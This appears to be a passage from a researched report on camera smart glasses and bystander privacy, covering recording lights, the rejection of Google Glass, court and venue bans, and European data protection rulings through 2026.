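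People may notice the light on a pair of glasses less often than these results suggest. The participants sat facing a laptop within arm's length, while a bystander may be across a street in the sun. On the other hand, people tend to look at faces, and the light on glasses is on the wearer's face. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) describes how the company enlarged the light from 0.9 to 2 millimetres in its second generation of glasses and made it blink. Blinking alone may add little. In a pilot test, Portnoff and colleagues found no significant improvement when the webcam light blinked once every two seconds, although their hardware could not blink faster. Meta reports "significant testing" of brightness and blinking but gives no figures.

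For *Mind the Gap*, a paper presented at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 525 people in mainland China about smart glasses, 293 as bystanders and 232 as current or potential wearers. Only 41% of the bystanders and 35% of the wearers thought the recording light was sufficient. Roughly two in five in each group thought it was too small. Similar shares of bystanders said that it disappears in bright surroundings, that strangers would not know what it means, and that a wearer could block it.

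The survey measured opinions and did not test whether participants could spot the light. The bystanders came from university mailing lists, and more than 80% of all participants had a degree. Everyone had also just seen photographs showing where the light is and an explanation of what it means. People on the street have not seen this information, so the survey probably overstates how well the public understands the light.

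Bystanders in the survey most often wanted a sound added (72%, compared with 59% of wearers). European data protection authorities also asked for audio cues in October 2026, according to SmarterArticles. Wang and colleagues found less enthusiasm when they interviewed ten pairs, each made up of a researcher or designer and an experienced wearer. The pairs discussed shutter sounds and spoken announcements, citing the Korean phone standard as a precedent, and one wearer called the idea of a sudden loud voice "so awkward". Meta's glasses make a shutter sound, but only the wearer can hear it.

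### Cameras that stop when the light fails

People have blocked or disabled recording lights, and since 2023 Meta has tried to prevent its cameras from working without them. Its second-generation glasses stop taking pictures if they detect something blocking the light. Meta (2026) announced in July that the glasses would also disable the camera if someone had tampered with or destroyed the light. It promised to remove advertisements for tampering services from its platforms and to sue people who sell those services. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported the change in Fortune as a crackdown on covert recording.

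A second update followed less than two months later (Bell, 2026, *Meta is closing a loophole that allowed people to record*). According to Outlook Business, it stops a recording if the wearer covers the light partway through, which suggests that the earlier version checked the light mainly when recording began. Meta also launched a campaign to explain the light to the public, a step the FCC had left to the telephone companies.

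The beep failed because a telephone recorder worked without its tone device, and the person who wanted to record secretly was the one who had to use it. Meta's approach avoids this weakness because the glasses disable their own camera when they detect tampering, so nobody has to check whether the wearer complies. But each fix works only against the kinds of tampering that Meta has anticipated, and it protects nobody from another maker's glasses. Meta can also change its own policy, whereas a telephone company could not lawfully drop the beep without the FCC's permission. Constantin (2026), in *Smart glasses privacy reckoning*, reported that while Meta was making the light harder to defeat, it was also testing always-on glasses that would keep the light off.

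### When a signal works

A signal can protect people only if they notice it, know what it means and have some way to respond. It also has to be hard to remove and come on whenever the device does something people would object to.

The last condition is becoming harder to meet. On Meta's newer glasses, the light comes on when the wearer takes a photo, films or streams, but stays off when the camera feeds an AI feature, such as translating a menu. Meta argues that people would stop noticing a light that blinked during every AI request. The concern is reasonable, since webcam owners had already learned to ignore an unexpected light. Meta also says that it takes steps to remove identifying information from what these features see, but a bystander cannot check that, and an unlit light no longer means that the camera is off. The FCC took the opposite approach and made the tone repeat throughout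 every recorded call, even though this annoyed people.

The best signal also depends on the place. In the interviews by Wang and colleagues, 80% of participants chose a ring of lights around the lens for public spaces, because anything more elaborate would be impractical in a crowd. Half of the researchers and designers accepted sounds for settings like meetings. For gyms and changing rooms, 60% to 70% wanted the glasses to turn off their cameras automatically. They did not trust any signal there, because a woman could already have been filmed undressing by the time she noticed a light.

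Requiring consent would not work in a crowd. The interviewees considered a system in which the glasses ask nearby people's phones for permission. Wearers rated it 5.8 out of 7 for protecting privacy but 2.6 for ease of use, and one said he might have to ask 100 people at a tourist site. All-party consent suits telephone calls because only a few people are involved and each can respond to the request.

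One wearer in the interviews asked, "What's the point of awareness? I know, but can I stop it?" A telephone caller who heard the beep could stop the recording by hanging up, but bystanders have weaker options. In the survey, depending on the setting, 52% to 80% said they would avoid the camera and 26% to 51% said they would ask the wearer to stop. At most 13% would complain to someone in authority, even in a gym, where a manager could make the wearer leave.

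## Google Glass and its rejection, 2012 to 2015

Google announced Glass in April 2012 and began taking orders from American software developers that June, at $1,500 for a prototype. It called the buyers Explorers and started delivering in spring 2013. *Google Glass While Driving* (Gershowitz, 2015) describes a frame without lenses that held a camera, a microphone and a small display above the right eye. Wearers woke it by tilting their head back or touching the frame, then said "O.K. Glass" and a command such as "Take a Picture". Google did not build in a separate recording light, so bystanders had to look for a glow in the display to judge whether the camera was running.

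### Bans on wearing Glass

Businesses began banning Glass before the first deliveries. In March 2013 the 5 Point Cafe, a Seattle bar near Amazon's offices, announced on Facebook that it was banning the device "in advance". The owner, Dave Meinert, admitted in MyNorthwest's *Seattle bar steps up as first to ban Google glasses* (2013) that he was partly joking to get a reaction. But he already stopped customers from filming one another, because people came to his "sometimes seedy, maybe notorious" bar expecting nobody to know about it. The ban extended this rule to Glass, and it lost him no customers because nobody owned the device yet.

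In June 2013, New Jersey's gambling regulator ordered Atlantic City's 12 casinos to bar customers from wearing Glass, even when it was off. Staff had to ask wearers to take it off and could remove anyone who refused. Parry (2013), in *Casinos ban gamblers from using Google Glass*, quotes the regulator's reasons for the ban. A poker player could broadcast his cards to a partner, which was already a crime, but prosecutors would struggle to prove it. Even an honest player wearing Glass would make others suspect cheating. A week later, Nevada's regulators encouraged casinos to do the same, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Gaming regulators caution casinos about Google Glass* (2013).

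Cinemas worried that customers would use Glass to pirate films. In January 2014 federal officers questioned a man who had worn Glass to a film in Columbus, Ohio, after the cinema chain AMC reported him. CBS News' *Ohio man questioned over Google Glass in theater* reports that the officers took no action, because the device held his prescription lenses and its recording function was inactive. That June, a week after Glass went on sale in Britain for £1,000, the trade body for over 90% of British cinemas said customers would be asked not to wear it in the auditorium, "whether the film is playing or not", as Silicon UK's *UK Cinema Trade Group Bans Google Glass* reported. The trade body could recommend a ban but not enforce one, according to GBH's *Google Glass Faces a Ban in British Movie Theaters* (2014). In October the American film studios, through their association the MPAA (2014), and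 cinema owners published a joint rule requiring customers to turn off all wearable recording devices and put them away at show time. Mangalindan's *Movie theaters* (2014) reports that the rule applied to smart watches as well as smart glasses.

Of these bans, only Meinert's was meant to protect bystanders. The casinos were protecting their games and the cinemas their films. Both already had rules against recording and staff to enforce them, while people who disliked being filmed over lunch had no organization to represent them.

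By 2013 people were calling wearers "Glassholes", and in February 2014 Google used the word in a list of advice to Explorers. It told them to ask permission before filming anyone, to switch Glass off wherever they would have to switch off a phone, and to answer strangers' questions patiently. The advice was sensible, but it dealt with how people used Glass, and people were insulted just for wearing it. Someone wearing Glass could be taken for a Glasshole even when it was switched off, whereas a "Kodak fiend" could close his camera case and look like everybody else.

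### What Google told Congress and the regulators

On 16 May 2013 members of the bipartisan privacy caucus in Congress sent Google eight questions, which EPIC's *Google Glass and Privacy* reproduces. They reminded the company that it had just paid $7 million to settle a case brought by 38 states over data it had collected from private Wi-Fi networks. They asked how it would keep Glass from collecting data about non-users without consent, and whether a wearer could use face recognition to identify someone.

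By 3 June Google had announced that it would not approve face recognition apps for Glass until it had strong privacy protections in place. The questions probably hastened this announcement, but Google had taken a similar position on its other products for several years.

Data protection authorities wrote to Google next, on 18 June. Jennifer Stoddart, Canada's privacy commissioner, and 36 counterparts from other countries and provinces complained that most of them had heard nothing from Google and knew about Glass mainly from the press. *Data protection authorities urge Google to address Google Glass concerns* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2013) lists their eight questions. The authorities asked what Google collected through Glass and what it did with the information. They also asked for the results of any privacy risk assessment and a chance to test the device.

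Peter Fleischer, Google's privacy counsel, replied nine days later. His letter is in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Response from Google to data protection authorities regarding Google Glass* (2013). He confirmed that Google would approve no face recognition apps "at this time" and said that developers could not turn off the display while the camera was in use. He did not say what Google collected about bystanders, shared no risk assessment, and sent a link to an introductory video instead of offering to let the authorities test the device. Scientific American's *Google Glass Privacy Concerns Persist in Congress* reported that Joe Barton, a Republican congressman from Texas, was "disappointed" with Google's answers to Congress and thought the company had left some questions unanswered.

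Fleischer also argued that spoken commands and button presses would help people understand what a wearer was doing. This was already doubtful because EPIC had noted that one developer's app took a picture when the wearer winked. In December 2013 Google added the same feature to Glass itself.

Neither exchange produced a binding rule. Officials obtained one useful promise from Google, on face recognition, but it was voluntary and only for the time being. Britain's data regulator saw no need for special measures against personal use, according to Engadget's *UK cinemas to ban Google Glass over piracy fears* (2014).

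### A traffic ticket and eight bills

American states were more concerned with drivers who wore Glass than with bystanders. On 29 October 2013 a California Highway Patrol officer stopped Cecilia Abadie near San Diego for driving at 80 miles per hour in a 65 zone, and also ticketed her for wearing Glass. The state's law against texting while driving permits hands-free devices, so he cited a rule against television and video screens in front of the driver. Abadie admitted wearing Glass but said it was off. In January 2014 the court acquitted her of the Glass charge because the officer could not prove that the device was on. It dismissed the speeding charge for lack of evidence, as *US driver acquitted over Google Glass ticket* (2014) reports.

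Commissioner John Blair, who heard the case, thought the screen rule could be broad enough to cover Glass, according to the Associated Press. Gershowitz, a law professor, doubted it because the rule concerns a screen that shows a "television broadcast or video signal", and Glass wearers mostly used the display for messages, photos and social media. He expected most states' laws to have similar gaps, since few legislators had imagined a device worn on the driver's face.

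Legislators in eight states introduced bills to restrict driving with Glass. The first were in Delaware and West Virginia in 2013, and six more states followed after Abadie's ticket. None of the bills had become law by the time Google stopped selling Glass. In an article published in December 2015, Gershowitz reported that he could find no state statute that specifically prohibited driving with Glass.

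Most of the bills would have been hard to enforce. Those in Delaware, New Jersey, West Virginia and Wyoming would have banned "using" a head-mounted display, so police would have faced the same problem of proof as in San Diego. New York's bill presumed that anyone visibly wearing a device was using it, but a driver could rebut this by saying that it was off. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Missouri would have banned wearing one, as the casinos had done, although Missouri's texting law applied only to drivers aged 21 or under.

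Google lobbied against bills to ban driving with Glass in at least three states. CBS News' *Google lobbies against ban on driving with Google Glass* reports that Google mainly argued that legislation was premature while so few people had the device. "Who are they fooling?" asked Illinois state senator Ira Silverstein, who thought it obvious that Google meant to sell Glass widely. A Google representative sent news of Abadie's acquittal to the sponsor of Delaware's bill to show that courts disliked such prosecutions, but Benjamin Kramer, the sponsor in Maryland, took the acquittal as proof that only a ban on wearing Glass while driving would work.

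Kramer's bill went furthest. A House committee reported against it in 2014, but he brought it back in February 2015, after Google had ended consumer sales. The new version reached the Senate, where a committee rejected it (Maryland General Assembly, *Motor Vehicles*, 2015).

Abadie's acquittal had exposed a gap in the law, as Abigail Roberson's defeat had in 1902, but there was less pressure to close it. Roberson had been humiliated, whereas Abadie had only avoided a traffic ticket. Gershowitz knew of only a few people who had ever driven with Glass, and no one had yet been hurt in a Glass crash. Two months after the acquittal, Massachusetts legislators changed the law in one day to protect women photographed on trolleys, but Google, unlike the men who took those photographs, had lobbyists.

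### What café customers thought

Newspaper stories about bans and insults do not show how common the hostility was. The best evidence comes from *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno, 2014), a study of people near a pair of glasses that resembled Glass. The researchers held 12 sessions in eight cafés in spring and summer 2013. One researcher sat working in video glasses with a dummy camera attached, and another then interviewed nearby customers who had reacted to the glasses or had probably noticed them. They spoke to 31 people.

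Even in this group, 11 had not paid particular attention to the glasses. Once they knew what such glasses could do, 16 were indifferent to being near them, 12 were negative and one was positive. Ten thought recording with glasses was like recording with a phone, and eight thought it was different. Several of the indifferent people reasoned that street cameras and phones were already filming them.

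Those who objected mostly disliked the secrecy. Sixteen of the 31 people mentioned that glasses could record more subtly than other cameras, and one dance student, imagining someone wearing them near her conversation, asked, "Does it blink?" Others feared that people could be identified. A foster parent worried that someone could recognise the children in her care, and a woman in social services worried about abusive men searching for former partners. A retired biologist said he would judge the wearer and see no problem "if he doesn't look like a pervert".

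Seventeen people wanted wearers to ask before recording them, while seven did not want this or did not care. Some of the seventeen said asking everyone would be impractical. Twelve were interested in a device that would block cameras, though one of them wanted it more for security cameras than for glasses.

The numbers are only a rough guide. The researchers looked for people who seemed to have noticed the glasses, which probably raised the share with strong opinions, and they did not approach anyone deep in conversation, who might have minded most. Their glasses also recorded nothing. Still, among people who had just learned that the person at the next table might be filming them, indifference was at least as common as dislike.

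Twelve of the 31 customers were critical, so a wearer in a busy café would have had several people nearby who objected to the device. The wearer would have faced a complaint if even one of them spoke up.

National polling provides little evidence of what bystanders feared about Glass. EPIC cited a 2014 Pew survey as evidence of opposition to Glass, because 53% of Americans thought it would be a change for the worse if most people wore devices that constantly showed them information. But that question was about implants and displays and did not mention cameras.

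### Why Glass failed

In May 2014 Google let anyone in the United States buy Glass, still as a $1,500 prototype. In January 2015 it announced the end of the Explorer programme and stopped selling Glass to consumers. It never published sales figures. By one estimate that Gershowitz cites, about 240,000 people were using Glass in June 2014. Analysts had expected Google to cut the price to $600 and sell more than 20 million a year by 2018.

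The $1,500 price is the simplest explanation for Glass's low sales, although it cannot explain why people who already had Glass lost interest. Researchers who study such glasses often blame hostility over privacy, and the risk of being insulted probably did discourage some buyers. But most of the café customers were not hostile, and most of the formal bans had aims other than protecting privacy.

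Explorers had trouble finding a use for Glass. They complained that they had to repeat or correct their commands, and their phones already did nearly everything Glass did. In November 2014 Reuters contacted 16 companies that made Glass apps, and nine had stopped or abandoned their projects, mostly because they had too few customers or because of the device's limitations. Surgeons and factory workers, who needed information while their hands were busy, found Glass more useful, and Google sold a version to businesses until 2023. But this success is also consistent with the view that price or privacy concerns led consumers to reject Glass, because in a workplace the employer pays for the device and colleagues know why someone is wearing it.

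Glass's appearance and privacy concerns both contributed to its rejection, and their effects are hard to separate. Its conspicuous design embarrassed some wearers and also let bystanders see whom to object to. The same camera in ordinary-looking glasses would have drawn fewer insults because fewer people would have known it was there.

The glasses that Facebook and Ray-Ban released in 2021 come close to testing these explanations, because they looked ordinary and cost $299, a fifth of the price of Glass. The companies had sold about 300,000 pairs by February 2023, but fewer than 10% of buyers were using them each month, according to an internal document that The Wall Street Journal reported that year. A low price and a familiar shape were therefore not enough to keep most buyers wearing camera glasses.

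The second generation came out in October 2023 with a better camera and speakers, and an AI assistant was added soon afterwards. EssilorLuxottica had sold 2 million pairs by early 2025 and sold 7 million AI glasses during that year, about 29 times the estimated number of Glass users. The companies had also added styles and spent more on marketing, so better features do not explain all of these sales. Glass seems to have failed mainly because it was not useful enough, with its price a close second reason. Privacy complaints seem to have mattered mainly because Glass was so easy to recognise.

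### What the new glasses changed

The rejection of Glass settled little about camera glasses in general. No court had ruled on filming people with them, and no state had passed a law about it. The insult "Glasshole" fell out of use along with the device, while the cinemas' rule survived because it covered all wearable devices. Google's ban on face recognition apps applied only to Glass. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed that they could identify strangers by sending video from Meta's glasses to a face search service.

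Meta and its partner addressed the wearers' objections by making glasses that were cheaper and better looking than Google Glass, and the early models had no display to distract a driver. They also responded to one complaint from bystanders by adding a recording light, though people can miss or misread it.

Putting cameras in ordinary-looking frames worsened bystanders' main complaint, which was secrecy. One of the café customers had expected the problem to shrink with time, because "if it gets popular people would be clued in". Camera glasses are now popular and many people know they exist, but that does not help anyone tell which sunglasses in a room contain a camera. In 2013 a casino guard could enforce the New Jersey order by looking at faces, whereas a guard today has to inspect each frame or treat everyone in thick-rimmed glasses as a suspect.

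Gershowitz also urged legislators to ban driving with devices like Glass before prescription versions became common, because drivers would then need the devices to see the road. In March 2014 Google had agreed with Luxottica, Ray-Ban's owner and now part of EssilorLuxottica, to design frames for Glass. Meta's glasses have offered prescription lenses from the start. A cinema that applies the 2014 rule to a short-sighted customer wearing them now has to ask him to bring a second pair or watch the film out of focus.

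## Venue bans and data protection rules for camera glasses since 2021

Courts, schools and pubs began banning smart glasses in 2026 without waiting for legislation that mentioned them. They relied on their power to decide who could enter, as James Bradley had on his beach in 1891. Data protection authorities had no such power, so they had to work out what a general law, written before Facebook and Ray-Ban put their glasses on sale, required of wearers and manufacturers.

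### Bans at the door

New York's court system adopted one of the broadest rules. The court administrator Justin Barry (2026), in *Prohibition Against Smart Glasses in Court Facilities*, told the state's administrative judges that from 20 July nobody could enter a court building with smart glasses. He defined them as "eyewear or headwear containing a camera, microphone, computer or other technology" that lets the user record video or audio, with or without prescription lenses. The ban applies to litigants, lawyers, witnesses, relatives and court employees. Visitors must hand their smart glasses to uniformed officers and get them back when they leave. Posters in English and Spanish advise people with prescription smart glasses to bring an ordinary pair as well.

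Secret recording in court was already illegal in New York, and Barry gave that as the reason for the ban. The ban made enforcement easier because a court officer needs to know only that a visitor has the glasses, not whether they are on. In San Diego, by contrast, Cecilia Abadie was cleared of a traffic charge because the officer could not prove that her Google Glass was on.

Philadelphia's courts had already banned smart glasses in March, except with a court's prior authorisation, and neighbouring Montgomery County had followed in May, according to virtual.reality.news. The New York State Bar Association's *New York State Court System Bans Wearing Smart Glasses in Court Buildings* traces the concern to earlier in the year, when members of Mark Zuckerberg's security team wore them at court.

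In London, a man under cross-examination used smart glasses to receive answers while he testified. The judge noticed that he seemed to "pause quite a bit", Gizmodo reports. This abuse differs from recording, and New York's definition would not cover glasses that only show text or play sound. That gap is probably small, because even basic models usually have a microphone for phone calls.

The courts of England and Wales announced in August 2026 that staff would confiscate Meta glasses at the entrance and return them when the owner left. Taking pictures in court without permission was already contempt of court, which can bring up to two years in prison (Legal Cheek, *Courts ban Meta glasses*, 2026). Visitors may still carry smartphones (Winson, *Users who bring Meta glasses into courts or tribunals*), although a phone records just as well. The distinction makes sense if the objection is to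 secret recording. But the courts service's spokesperson named only Meta glasses, while New York's definition covers every make.

The pub chain Wetherspoon had already banned "creepy spy glasses" from more than 800 pubs, according to City AM's *Meta glasses court ban sparks privacy warning for City businesses*. Reuters' *Countries weigh banning smart glasses over privacy concerns* (2026) reports that Oslo banned smart glasses in schools in August, and that British cinema operators were introducing bans or restrictions the same month. In September, Australia's government began considering a ban in its own workplaces.

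Most venues that banned Google Glass in 2013 and 2014 did so to protect their games or films. Cinemas still worry about piracy, but the pubs and schools that banned camera glasses in 2026 seem to have done so to protect the people inside.

To enforce a ban, staff have to recognise the glasses. When Philadelphia's courts announced theirs, they had no plans to inspect visitors' eyewear. According to Gizmodo, the Ray-Ban model has visible cameras, but guards would need to learn what to look for on others. Even without inspections, a ban means that a wearer who is noticed cannot claim the glasses are allowed. A venue's ban does not protect people from being recorded on the pavement outside.

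### Women filmed in the street and reviewers in Nairobi

Many of the complaints were about filming on the street. In Britain, concern grew after the BBC reported that a wearer of Meta's glasses had filmed a woman without her consent, according to Digital Watch's *AI smart glasses raise new privacy and safeguarding concerns*. In September 2026 Paris prosecutors announced several investigations into covert filming of women on the street. The CNIL reminds wearers that taking a person's picture without consent in a private place is punishable under French criminal law by up to a year in prison and a €45,000 fine, but these women were filmed in public.

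Bystanders sometimes notice when someone is recording. SmarterArticles reports that in August, witnesses at a children's spray pool in Boston confronted a man who, they told police, was recording children with a phone and camera sunglasses. Police seized both devices, and he has pleaded not guilty to the charges. If the witnesses are right, the phone may have helped them notice him, and a man using only the glasses would have been harder to spot.

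In the other scandal, two Swedish newspapers found that Meta's contractors in Nairobi, Kenya, were labelling videos from the glasses, which companies do to improve their AI. The contractors told reporters that they had seen "sex scenes filmed with the smart glasses", according to BGR's *New Investigation Reveals Smart Glasses Are Recording Your Most Private Moments*. Others had reportedly seen people using the bathroom. The wearers probably did not know that anyone would watch their videos.

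Politis' *Europe Sounds Alarm Over Smart Glasses* reports that Meta says photos and videos stay on the device unless the wearer chooses to share them. The investigation found that the AI features cannot work without sending data to the company, and that wearers cannot opt out of this. Both statements can be true, because a wearer can keep a holiday photo private, but one who asks the AI about the scene in front of her sends Meta the scene, including anyone in it.

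A class action in California accuses Meta of failing to disclose that contractors review the videos. Customers can say the company misled them, but that claim is harder for a stranger in the background to make, having bought nothing and read no terms. Contract law failed for the same reason in the 1890s, when advertisers used portraits of people they had never dealt with.

A January 2026 survey by the CNIL, the French data protection authority, found before most of these stories broke that 67% of respondents thought smart glasses threatened privacy. UODO, its Polish counterpart, repeats the figure in its advice to the public. Agreeing in a survey that a device is a threat takes little effort, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people would object to a wearer at the next table. Most of the café customers interviewed in 2013 did not object to one.

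### When the wearer is exempt from data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, covers the handling of any information about an identifiable person, whatever the device. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, saw no urgent need for a law specific to smart glasses because the GDPR already provided principles and enforcement tools (EDPS, 2019).

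The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, did not publish a common view on applying those principles until 13 October 2026, five years after Facebook's glasses went on sale. Its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) begins with who is responsible. The GDPR places most duties on the *controller*, whoever decides why and how personal data are processed. With smart glasses, this could be the wearer, the manufacturer, the company running the AI, or several of them jointly.

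The GDPR often does not apply to wearers because its *household exemption* excludes a person's purely private activities. The board's examples are sending a video only to a relative or friend and using the glasses for private translation. The exemption ends when the wearer posts the video on a public social media account or uses the glasses for professional or political purposes. The wearer then becomes a controller and must, among other things, inform the people in the picture.

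Under the EDPB's example, a tourist who films a busy square and sends the video to her sister is exempt, because only a relative receives it. But its news release describes the exempt case as recording a video *of* family or friends, and the strangers in the square are neither. In September, the Hamburg data protection authority concluded that wearers would generally not be allowed to record people outside their close family and friends, according to MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026).

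The strict view has some support from the EU's highest court. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, had put up a camera after attacks on his house. In 2014 the court ruled that his recording was not purely private because the camera also covered the public footpath. The board cites this case when it insists on a narrow exemption. But his camera was fixed and recorded the same path all day, unlike a tourist who films a square once. The law firm Noerr argues for a wider exemption in *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces*. Until a court rules on camera glasses, it will be unclear whether the exemption covers the tourist.

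### What the makers owe to bystanders

The board is much clearer about companies. The GDPR applies to the manufacturer and the AI provider even when the wearer is exempt. A provider can be a controller in its own right when it answers the wearer's question about her surroundings by analysing an image that includes other people. If our tourist asks what the building across the square is, the company that answers her has all of a controller's duties to the strangers in the image, even though she may have none under the GDPR.

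A controller needs a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. The board thinks a company could hardly get consent from bystanders, because it has no relationship with them and no way to contact them. Asking people after filming them does not count, because consent has to come first.

The main alternative to consent is "legitimate interest", which lets a company use personal data if it has a legitimate reason and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The board does not rule this out, but thinks it would be especially hard to justify for AI training and other commercial uses beyond what the wearer asked for, because bystanders do not expect such uses and often do not know that the glasses recorded them. Answering the tourist's question is therefore easier to defend than keeping her picture to train the next model. Hamburg went further and concluded that Meta would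 usually have no legal basis for the training.

The board also decided that companies "should not rely on the users' actions" to keep bystanders informed, whereas much earlier guidance was addressed to wearers. In June 2026 the CNIL published a compendium of recommendations from the data protection authorities of the G7 countries and several European bodies. The CNIL itself advised wearers to tell people nearby when the glasses are active, switch them off wherever phones are prohibited, and get explicit consent before publishing someone's picture. Google had given its Explorers similar advice in 2014, but those who did not care what strangers thought had little reason to follow it.

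Other recommendations in the compendium concern design. Canada's privacy commissioner told the public to prefer devices with a physical mute button or a slide that covers the lens. The Berlin Group, an international working group of regulators, suggested that very small devices could broadcast a signal instead of using a light. It also wanted employees to be free to refuse smart glasses at work without suffering for it. Most of this advice predates the current glasses, some of it by more than ten years, and the compendium is meant as an overview that might help to produce a common position later.

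By October the EDPB was more specific about signals. It wants lights visible in many lighting conditions, audible cues such as a shutter click, and commands that the wearer has to speak aloud. These should be impossible or difficult to disable, and the glasses should not record while the light is covered. The board also suggests phone alerts for people who opt in, and frames that look different from ordinary glasses.

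Of these proposals, distinctive frames would help bystanders most, because they would warn people before anyone started recording. They would also remove a main attraction of Meta's glasses, which is that they look like Ray-Bans. Phone alerts would reach only people already worried enough about smart glasses to sign up. A spoken command identifies the wearer, and in the Hamburg authority's tests Meta's wake phrase worked almost exclusively when the wearer said it. But a manufacturer can add silent controls later, as Google did with the wink.

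PPC Land reports that the Hamburg testers judged the existing light unreliable because its visibility depends on distance, angle and surrounding brightness. The EDPB also found that many bystanders do not know the glasses are recording them.

None of this binds a manufacturer directly. The document gives preliminary views, not formal guidelines, and names no company, according to *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* (Rijo, 2026). A national authority would have to open a case against a company and decide it under the GDPR itself. Still, regulators' questions have led to product changes before. The larger, blinking light on Meta's newer glasses was a response to the Irish and Italian inquiries of 2021, according to *Ray-Ban Meta AI Glasses a Hit but Face Privacy Concerns*. However, the companies chose that remedy themselves, and it did not satisfy the regulators.

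### Norway's plan for a temporary ban

Norway's government decided that existing law was not enough. On 25 August 2026 the digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, was considering a ban on certain features, such as recognising other people's faces in public, according to CTV News. Six weeks later the ministry's press release, *Vil innføre midlertidig forbud mot KI-briller* (2026), announced a planned temporary ban on the glasses themselves in selected places and an expert group to advise on permanent national rules.

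Slashdot's *Norway Plans Temporary Ban on Smart Glasses* (2026) lists the places the ban would cover as parks, beaches, museums, shopping centres, schools, nurseries, health facilities, gyms and public events. Wearers could still use the glasses privately. As of October, legislation was planned but no ban was in force.

A gym or museum could enforce such a ban at reception, but a park has nobody to check visitors' eyewear, so the police would have to rely on complaints from people who recognised the glasses. Bradley's Kodak ban worked on an open beach because his police were already there and a Kodak was a box they could easily see.

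A temporary ban lets the government act before it knows what the permanent rules should be, but it may be hard to lift. People who bought glasses for use at home will have bought them knowing the rule, and the expert group will have little unrestricted use in Norway to study.

### The German argument about disguised recorders

At the end of July 2026, Hamburg's data protection commissioner announced that he intended to ban the use of Meta's glasses in public spaces because wearers can switch on the camera at any time and film people indiscriminately. In October, the EDPB cited another Hamburg initiative to propose a ban in public transport and swimming pools. This ban would cover a smaller area and be easier to enforce, since both have staff.

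Germany may be able to go further than this without a new law. Its act on data protection in telecommunications and digital services already prohibits making, selling or owning some transmitting devices. The ban covers devices that look like something else or are hidden in an everyday object, and that are particularly suited to, and intended for, recording people without their noticing. In 2017 the Federal Network Agency used an earlier version of this rule against Cayla, an internet-connected doll with a microphone, and told parents to destroy it.

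Camera glasses easily fit the first part of the definition. The dispute would be about what they are intended for. Meta can point to the recording light and to the updates that disable the camera when someone tampers with it. Its critics can answer that a recorder is still secret if people don't notice its light, and Hamburg's test results would support that argument. But the agency was dealing with a child's toy in 2017, and a ban now would make criminals of people who bought their glasses from an ordinary optician.

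In August the human rights organisation HateAid lodged a criminal complaint against Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and other eyewear companies, according to Eunews. The complaint could bring the question to prosecutors.

### Brussels and California

Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have asked for a coordinated European position on smart glasses, citing face recognition, poor protection for bystanders and new forms of violence against women. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, has also called for action in *Covert surveillance through “smart” glasses must not become the norm in Europe*. The European Commission had proposed no specific legislation by October. In early December, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen acknowledged the need for safeguards but said she was confident in the existing rules, as Soares (2026) reports in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart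 Glasses Footage*.

Those rules may soon change in the companies' favour. The member states are backing amendments to the GDPR that would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI training and remove people's unconditional right to object. The EDPB argued in October that legitimate interest would be particularly hard to use as a basis for pictures of bystanders. Companies would still have to weigh their interest against the bystanders' rights, but the law would already treat AI training as a legitimate aim. Governments that want better protection from smart glasses are therefore helping to weaken one of the main current protections, probably because they are thinking about Europe's AI industry as a whole rather than glasses.

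In California, a bill on the subject reached the governor, who vetoed it in September 2026.

### What wearers gain, and the case against bans

With its statement, the EDPB published *The connected gaze* (Bruna, 2026), a study it had commissioned at the CNIL's suggestion. The sociologist Yann Bruna interviewed 22 people between March and August 2026. He found the seven who used smart glasses mainly through social media groups for enthusiasts, and the 15 who did not through chains of acquaintances, which he extended to include rural people and those with less education. The sample is too small to show how common any view is, but the interviews describe reasons for wearing the glasses that most of the regulators' documents mention only briefly.

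Wearers liked filming what they saw without getting out a phone and framing the shot. One was frustrated that he had forgotten his glasses on a beach walk, because a phone would not share exactly what he saw. Younger interviewees wanted first-person videos for Instagram and TikTok, even of dull work such as stacking supermarket shelves. These uses are also the most likely to record strangers, and the household exemption does not cover public posting.

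Bruna also found people using the glasses to collect evidence in everyday disputes. He describes those without glasses as caught "between resistance and regret", because some could imagine situations where a recording would have helped them. A woman followed home at night could film her pursuer without provoking him by raising a phone. But the glasses also let men secretly film women on the street, and a recording light that warned those women would also alert the pursuer.

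Blind people and those with poor sight have the strongest claim to use camera glasses. AI can describe what is in front of the wearer, such as the words on a sign or an obstacle. One interviewee, a former podiatrist, stressed this use. A phone is a poor substitute for someone with a white cane, because it takes up their other hand. The G7 compendium mentions glasses that warn people who have lost peripheral vision about hazards. It also describes an app that reminds people of household tasks and helps them remember information. Britain's data regulator accepted the app into a testing programme in 2024.

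New York's rule has no exception for blind litigants, who have to surrender the device that describes the courtroom to them. The advice to bring a regular pair does not help, because regular glasses cannot provide those descriptions. Norway's list of parks, shopping centres and health facilities includes many places where a blind person would most want a description. Virkkunen answered that medical and disability benefits do not exempt the glasses from European law. That is true, but it does not settle whether a ban is a proportionate way to apply that law.

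Critics of bans also say that people can still film secretly with other devices, and some see the alarm as a "privacy panic" that will fade. These arguments are weaker. Cheap spy cameras have been available for years, but only people who want one buy them, while Meta has sold camera glasses to millions of people who mostly wanted sunglasses and music.

An exception for disabled people would answer much of the case against bans, but staff would have to decide who qualifies, which could mean asking strangers to prove a disability at the door. Bystanders would also have no way to tell an exempt wearer from someone breaking the rule. Philadelphia's courts allow smart glasses with prior authorisation, so a blind litigant can settle the matter before arriving. A court can manage this because, unlike a swimming pool, it knows who is due to appear.

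## How long adjustment took, and why

New York passed a law protecting people's portraits from advertisers 15 years after the first Kodak went on sale. Congress took 73 years to set workable rules for police who tapped telephones. Each figure is an *adjustment lag*, the time between a technology's arrival and a given response to it, and depends on the date chosen for the arrival. Measured from the stated start dates, the lags range from less than a year to more than a century.

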